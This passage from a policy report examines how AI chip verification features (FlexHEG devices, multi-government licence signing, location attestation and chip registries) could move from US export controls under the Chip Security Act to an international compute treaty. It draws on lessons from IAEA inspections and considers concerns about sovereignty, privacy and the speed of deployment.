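Aarne and Petrie describe what such a body would do if states relied on FlexHEG. It would agree on a standard design, oversee production, keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and decide which chips were powerful enough to need oversight. It could keep one representative of each major bloc in a factory making the guarantee processors. Some machines might need authorisation from the body's representative before producing a different design. Aarne and Petrie would also accept separate oversight by each major state, or both arrangements together.

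Under separate oversight, each state would inspect the other. The United States and Russia did this under the 2010 New START treaty, which let each side inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Each state can use inspectors and equipment that it trusts, and doesn't have to persuade a committee before it responds. But smaller countries have to decide which rival to believe if the two disagree. Either side can also shut the inspectors out, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

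A common inspectorate would give smaller countries a finding they had helped to reach. It might also be slower, which matters because a cheater's lead grows while officials argue. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when cheating is worthwhile. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

**value of winning the AI race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheater wins < 1**

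Suppose a state values keeping the agreement at 1, winning at 1.5, and losing or catastrophe at 0, and thinks an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both sides. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it gives the state more than a 74% chance of winning. That chance might be close to 50% if the other side detected the cheating at once, but it would rise with every month of delay. These inputs are guesses, and a state that thought catastrophe less likely or valued winning more would be harder to deter.

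For a treaty between two rivals, it would make sense to share inspections but let each state decide how to respond. Joint teams could collect the evidence and publish the findings they agreed on. Both governments would get the raw results at the same time, so neither could delay the other's response by refusing to sign a report.

### When one government refuses to sign

If a treaty requires chips to have operating licences, several governments could hold the signing keys. Suppose governments A, B and C can all sign licences for chips in any of the three countries:

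| Signatures a chip needs | What happens if A refuses | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | The chip keeps running | B could license chips that it falsely reported lost |
| Any two | The chip keeps running if B and C sign | Two governments could shut down the third's chips |
| All three | The chip stops when its licence expires | One government could shut down everyone's chips |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip accept a licence signed by any one of the participating governments, so that they could disable the chip only if they all agreed to. This prevents abuse, but it makes the licence almost useless against a state that holds a key, because that state can sign its own licences. If three governments hold keys, requiring two signatures is a better compromise. Two rivals can't compromise this way, because the chip must require either one signature or both.

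Every government with a key would have to sign firmware updates that change the chips' rules. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version, so that a disagreement doesn't shut down the chips when that version expires.

Extensions create another way to cheat. If extending a firmware version took only one signature, a government might publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Inspectors could have each chip attest to its firmware version, but the government might claim that the chips running the old one had been lost in transit. A sealed signing device that numbered every signature might prevent secret extensions, though nobody has worked out the details.

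A refusal would do less damage if chips could still run small jobs or models that the governments had already approved as safe after the rules expired. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious model for a compute inspectorate, and both its successes and its worst failure are instructive. It was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of individual sites. The agency then began to use a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities and to tailor its inspections accordingly.

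A compute inspectorate that only visited declared data centres could fail in the same way. From the start, it would need supplier records, satellite images and the right to visit undeclared sites. It would also need tips from national intelligence agencies, which Aarne and Petrie expect it to get. The inspectors would have to treat those tips cautiously, since an agency might pass on only what suited its government.

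Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Each chip has its own identity and can prove it with a cryptographic signature, whereas inspectors have to measure plutonium and uranium, which come as powders, liquids and metals. Chips also become obsolete within several years, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

In other ways, chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab, but a forbidden training run may leave no trace on a chip once its memory has been erased. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model will probably fall each year, unlike the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Data centres also hold the private information of millions of people and companies that have nothing to do with the treaty.

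The biggest difference between the IAEA and a compute inspectorate is political. The IAEA's strictest inspections are for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the United States and China accept only limited inspections of their civilian facilities. A compute agreement would have to apply fully to both countries. The IAEA can also refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where either country could veto a response. A compute inspectorate could give both sides evidence, but it could not force either to comply.

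### Sovereignty and privacy

Governments may object to foreigners checking equipment in their territory, even where no treaty is involved. A data centre in Malaysia might have to answer pings from an American contractor, admit a BIS-approved auditor and send chips to a US embassy. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether measures like these would preserve global trust in US technology, and whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Tech Policy Press argues that tracking would need reliable international cooperation that doesn't exist today.

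Supporters can reply that buyers accept the checks as a condition of the sale, and that the United States already inspects some foreign customers. This is a fair answer for a company that can easily buy elsewhere, but less so for one that depends on Nvidia. It would help to use local auditors and servers, and to give the host government a copy of any finding about its territory. BIS could do both and still keep its power to refuse the next export.

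A list of every AI chip's location would also be valuable to spies and commercial rivals. The organisation holding it wouldn't have to share all of it. For instance, a server operator could report only a chip's distance from the server, and BIS would compare that with the address. An auditor would need the list only for the sites it was visiting.

The broader fear is that governments will use the system for surveillance. Aarne and Petrie reply that the owner of a FlexHEG device would always know what it was being asked to prove and could refuse. They also propose limiting the devices to specialised AI chips, keeping them out of personal computers and phones, and having states restrict their use in national law. The right to refuse protects an owner from secret searches, but it offers much less protection if a refusal counts as evidence of cheating or means the owner loses its licence. The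 treaty would therefore have to specify which questions inspectors could ask and who would hear an appeal.

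## Can a feature built for one objective serve another?

Supporters of export-control features often present them as a first step towards verifying an international agreement. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export checks are a chance to test mechanisms that broader AI agreements may need. CNAS also expects export enforcement to come before agreements. A treaty could use the same chips, but a rival government would do the checking instead of BIS, and the likely cheater would be a state instead of a smuggler.

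### What carries over

The firmware for location checks would also work for a treaty, because a chip that can sign a timed reply for BIS can sign one for any verifier. But the checks wouldn't be precise enough. An export official may only need to know that a chip is outside China, while a treaty partner needs to know that it is in the declared data centre and not in a secret one 10 km away. Inspectors or cameras would have to confirm that. The landmark servers would also need new operators, because a state won't rely on its rival's timings. Domestic regulators would gain little from location checks, since a developer could train a forbidden model on chips that are in their approved locations.

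A chip registry is the feature best suited to serving a second objective. Avellar and Grunewald point out that nobody can easily track or reclaim diverted chips, which makes any later agreement harder to verify. Rehman thinks the Chip Security Act should make Commerce's records of exported chips compulsory because they could be so useful for a treaty.

A list of exports omits every chip that stays in the United States and every Huawei chip, but a treaty registry would have to include them. Aarne and Petrie would also register some chipmaking machines. Owners would send failed FlexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder for a state to falsely report working chips as scrap. Changing the verifier would raise a secrecy problem, because companies that gave BIS their customers' locations in confidence might not want a rival government to see that information.

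Export controls, domestic licensing and international agreements can all use attestation to establish which chip is replying and what firmware it runs. A regulator or treaty partner may also want to know what the chip computed, and the treaty partner needs evidence that even a state's laboratories can't forge. Aarne and Petrie warn that chip makers often build security features deep into their proprietary systems, so governments would struggle to make other manufacturers copy those features. Ansari adds that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, owners have to replace the hardware.

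Offline licensing is harder to transfer. The circuit that checks a licence works the same way whoever signs it, but in Petrie's design the chip maker wires the public key into permanent memory. If that key belonged to BIS, the chip would accept only licences signed by BIS for as long as it worked, so a joint treaty body could license it only with BIS's help. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one government the power to disable their chips. Under domestic licensing, a developer could at least challenge a refused licence in court.

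Meters carry over poorly from domestic rules to a treaty, because Ansari recommends adapted counters for the first and a sealed processor like FlexHEG's for the second. The treaty meter would be a separate design, although regulators would learn from the domestic one how to combine readings and which operations to count. Export controls hardly need a meter unless the licence limits how much a buyer may compute.

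### Offering an American location system to China

Suppose that by 2030 Nvidia's servers regularly check the location of most of its chips to catch smugglers. The United States and China then agree to keep all their AI chips in declared data centres. The United States declares 100,000 chips at a site in Texas and offers Nvidia's location records as proof.

Chinese officials would have no reason to doubt the physics. If one of their own servers received a signed reply within a fifth of a millisecond, a device holding that chip's key would have to be within 30 km. But Nvidia's records also depend on facts that China would have to take on trust:

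| What the United States needs to prove | Why China couldn't accept Nvidia's records | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Each key belongs to one real chip | Nvidia installs the keys and could have kept copies | Inspectors test random chips in person; both sides supervise key creation for new chips |
| The replies were as fast as the records show | Nvidia's servers do the timing | China runs its own server near the site and chooses the random numbers |
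| The chips run honest firmware | Nvidia signs the firmware and the certificates that vouch for it | Both sides review the code and keep their own lists of keys and approved firmware |
| The chips are in the declared building | Timing can't rule out a building nearby | Inspections, seals or cameras |
| The United States has no undeclared chips | The servers only check chips on Nvidia's list | Joint factory records and visits to undeclared sites |

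Copied keys would be especially hard to detect remotely. If Nvidia had kept copies of 10,000 keys, a server in Texas could answer for 10,000 chips that were at a secret site, and every response time would be consistent with chips in Texas. China would not notice the deception even if it measured those times from its own server next door.

Inspectors could detect this by visiting the site, disconnecting a few chips from the network and having each sign a new random number. If 10% of the declared chips were missing and the inspectors asked for 30 at random, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Future chips might get their identity from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy, but Ansari says this method needs more research.

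With all these fixes, the treaty system would keep the chips' ability to reply and the method for turning delays into distances. China would run its own servers, and both sides would have to agree on new lists and inspections. The system would also have to let the United States check chips in China. American officials might believe Nvidia's records of its chips there, but those records wouldn't cover Huawei's chips, so Huawei would have to add a compatible reply function and let American engineers examine it.

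If the treaty also required sealed cases around the chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make the cases for the other side's chips, since each would have a good reason to build a case the other couldn't open. They wouldn't have each side make the other's guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other side's chips.

### What early use would provide

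Using chip checks for export controls could show how often honest owners fail them. If BIS checked a million chips every day and one check in 100,000 failed for an innocent reason, such as a network fault, it would get about ten false alarms a day. It would be much better to learn this while enforcing export controls, at a data centre in Malaysia for example, than after wrongly accusing a rival country of breaking a treaty that uses the same checks.

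Early use would also mean that many chips already had the features by the time of any agreement. CNAS argues that governments could require security features in the most powerful chips without using them immediately, then respond quickly if a new threat appeared. Aarne and Petrie think verifying claims about exported chips may be one of the first uses of such hardware, partly because many buyers would want to prove they were obeying their export licences. Developers or states could also start showing each other evidence informally, which might lead to a formal agreement.

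A system built for American export controls could be easier to extend to allies than to rivals. Allies share many American aims, so they would have fewer reasons than China to suspect a backdoor. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, an article by Kit Conklin, recommends the Act's approach as a model for allied export controls. It also proposes that a trusted third party monitor the American system alongside BIS and a chip company.

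However, a feature's record against smugglers may be weak evidence of how well it would withstand a state. In the Super Micro case, the alleged methods were replicas, false paperwork and a hair dryer. A location system could work well for years without anyone trying to extract a key from a chip. CNAS recommends paying outsiders to find weaknesses and using the features in increasingly difficult settings, which would provide better evidence than a low rate of smuggling.

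### How early use could backfire

China may refuse to accept a feature as neutral evidence if the United States first used it against Chinese buyers. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, July 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson, responding to the Chip Security Act and two related bills, told the United States to "stop politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The statement addressed all three bills, so it doesn't show that Beijing objects to location checks in particular. But an American negotiator who later proposed those checks would be asking China to adopt something it already associated with sanctions.

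Buyers might also switch to chips without the features, which would hurt American companies and leave fewer chips that could provide evidence for a later agreement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered in June for the House defence bill, would let Commerce waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

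A third risk is that governments will find new uses for a feature once it is in place. Conklin supports the Act because it would check a chip's location without monitoring what its user does, but the same article recommends that BIS also monitor which foreign companies use the tracked chips through the cloud. This makes sense because a barred company can rent a chip remotely, which a location check would not detect. Still, a buyer who had agreed only to location checks might worry that a later firmware update would report more than location.

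Domestic users could face the same problem if Nvidia put the same firmware on chips sold in the United States. A later government could order American owners to turn on the location reports, or could use the same channel to collect more information. Companies that expected this would have a reason to oppose even a modest export feature.

These risks are greater for a feature that can disable a chip than for one that only sends a report. Aarne and Petrie note that a government can enforce export controls with a mechanism that other countries don't trust, but that openness about how it works would probably still help sales.

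### What the Chip Security Act would study next

The Act's sponsors expect the first features to need improvement. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would assess stronger features once, then again each year for three years. It would examine ways to prevent tampering, along with their cost, their effect on performance and any new weaknesses they might introduce. Commerce wouldn't have to require any of the features it assessed.

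Each assessment would also estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. That estimate could be valuable for a treaty, because FlexHEG's designers can't say what an attack on their device would cost.

The stated aims of the assessments are mostly to enforce export controls and protect American industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier marked-up draft from July of that year, includes two subjects for study that the June 2026 text omits: ways to verify what chips are computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The draft also includes the much broader aim of serving any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce considered appropriate.

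Commerce could still study both subjects under a general clause about preventing unauthorised use. But the June text includes plans for stronger export enforcement and doesn't mention treaty verification. Narrower aims may make the Act easier for foreign buyers to accept but also lead to less research on the features that a treaty would need most.

### How long new features take to spread

A firmware update can reach chips that are already in use, as long as their owners install it. BIS could make installation a condition of future sales, but it couldn't update a chip that smugglers had already taken to China. Features that need new silicon take far longer. The 2024 estimate was 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for wide deployment, so a project that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and January 2035.

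The deployment time depends on how fast sales grow. Suppose the computing power sold each year grows by a constant factor g, and has done so for a long time. If owners don't retire any chips, the total stock grows at the same rate. The share of the stock that has a new feature, t years after every new chip starts to include it, is then:

**1 − 1/gᵗ**

The growth rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them:

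| Growth in annual sales | Share with the feature after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 97% |

New chips can therefore make up most of the stock quite quickly, especially since owners retire old ones. The chips without the feature can still be a problem, because their number keeps growing until the feature arrives. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents today, roughly Epoch AI's count, and the stock doubles every year. About 57 million H100-equivalents will lack the feature if it arrives in 18 months, and 320 million will lack it if it takes four years.

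Four years after that later date, those 320 million chips would be only 6% of the total, but 16 times today's entire stock. Many would probably be too slow for frontier training by then, but a treaty that could tolerate only 10,000 hidden chips would still need some other way to account for the 320 million.

It makes sense to start the registry and location firmware now, because they help with export controls immediately and every unrecorded sale makes a later census harder. Decisions about new silicon are also urgent if governments want to use it in the 2030s. In the doubling example, each year of delay doubles the number of chips that will never have the feature.

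### Design choices that keep later uses open

Chip makers could publish how a chip creates its keys, responds to a location check and verifies its firmware. Huawei could then build chips that reply in the same format, and foreign engineers could look for backdoors long before treaty talks began. Keeping the design secret would offer little protection against a treaty partner. Aarne and Petrie make the same argument about production checks, where the main attackers would be the participating states, which would already know how the checks worked.

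A chip should also be able to change verifiers. The key that proves its identity can be permanent, but the keys that determine whose instructions it accepts should be replaceable. Attackers might try to exploit this by installing a key of their own. As a safeguard, the chip could accept a new verifier only if both the old verifier and the owner had signed the change.

The part of the chip that reports its location should not be able to shut the chip down. A buyer's engineers could then confirm that a failed location check wouldn't shut down their data centre. But a chip with no off-switch can't enforce a licence later. Manufacturers could include an inactive off-switch, but owners would have to trust that nobody would activate it. For most exports, it would be better to leave it out. If BIS wanted operating licences for its riskiest shipments, it could require separate firmware for those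 customers. Huizenga's text would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and buyer.

Finally, the law should limit which facts a government can collect, who may see them and what the government may do with them. Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, to make location checks depend on hardware changes or to apply the Act's rules to chips in the United States. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce might still be able to do some of these things under another law. An explicit ban would reassure American owners more than Chinese officials, who know that Congress could repeal it. Chinese officials would have better reason to trust a chip if their own engineers had examined it and found no way to switch it off.
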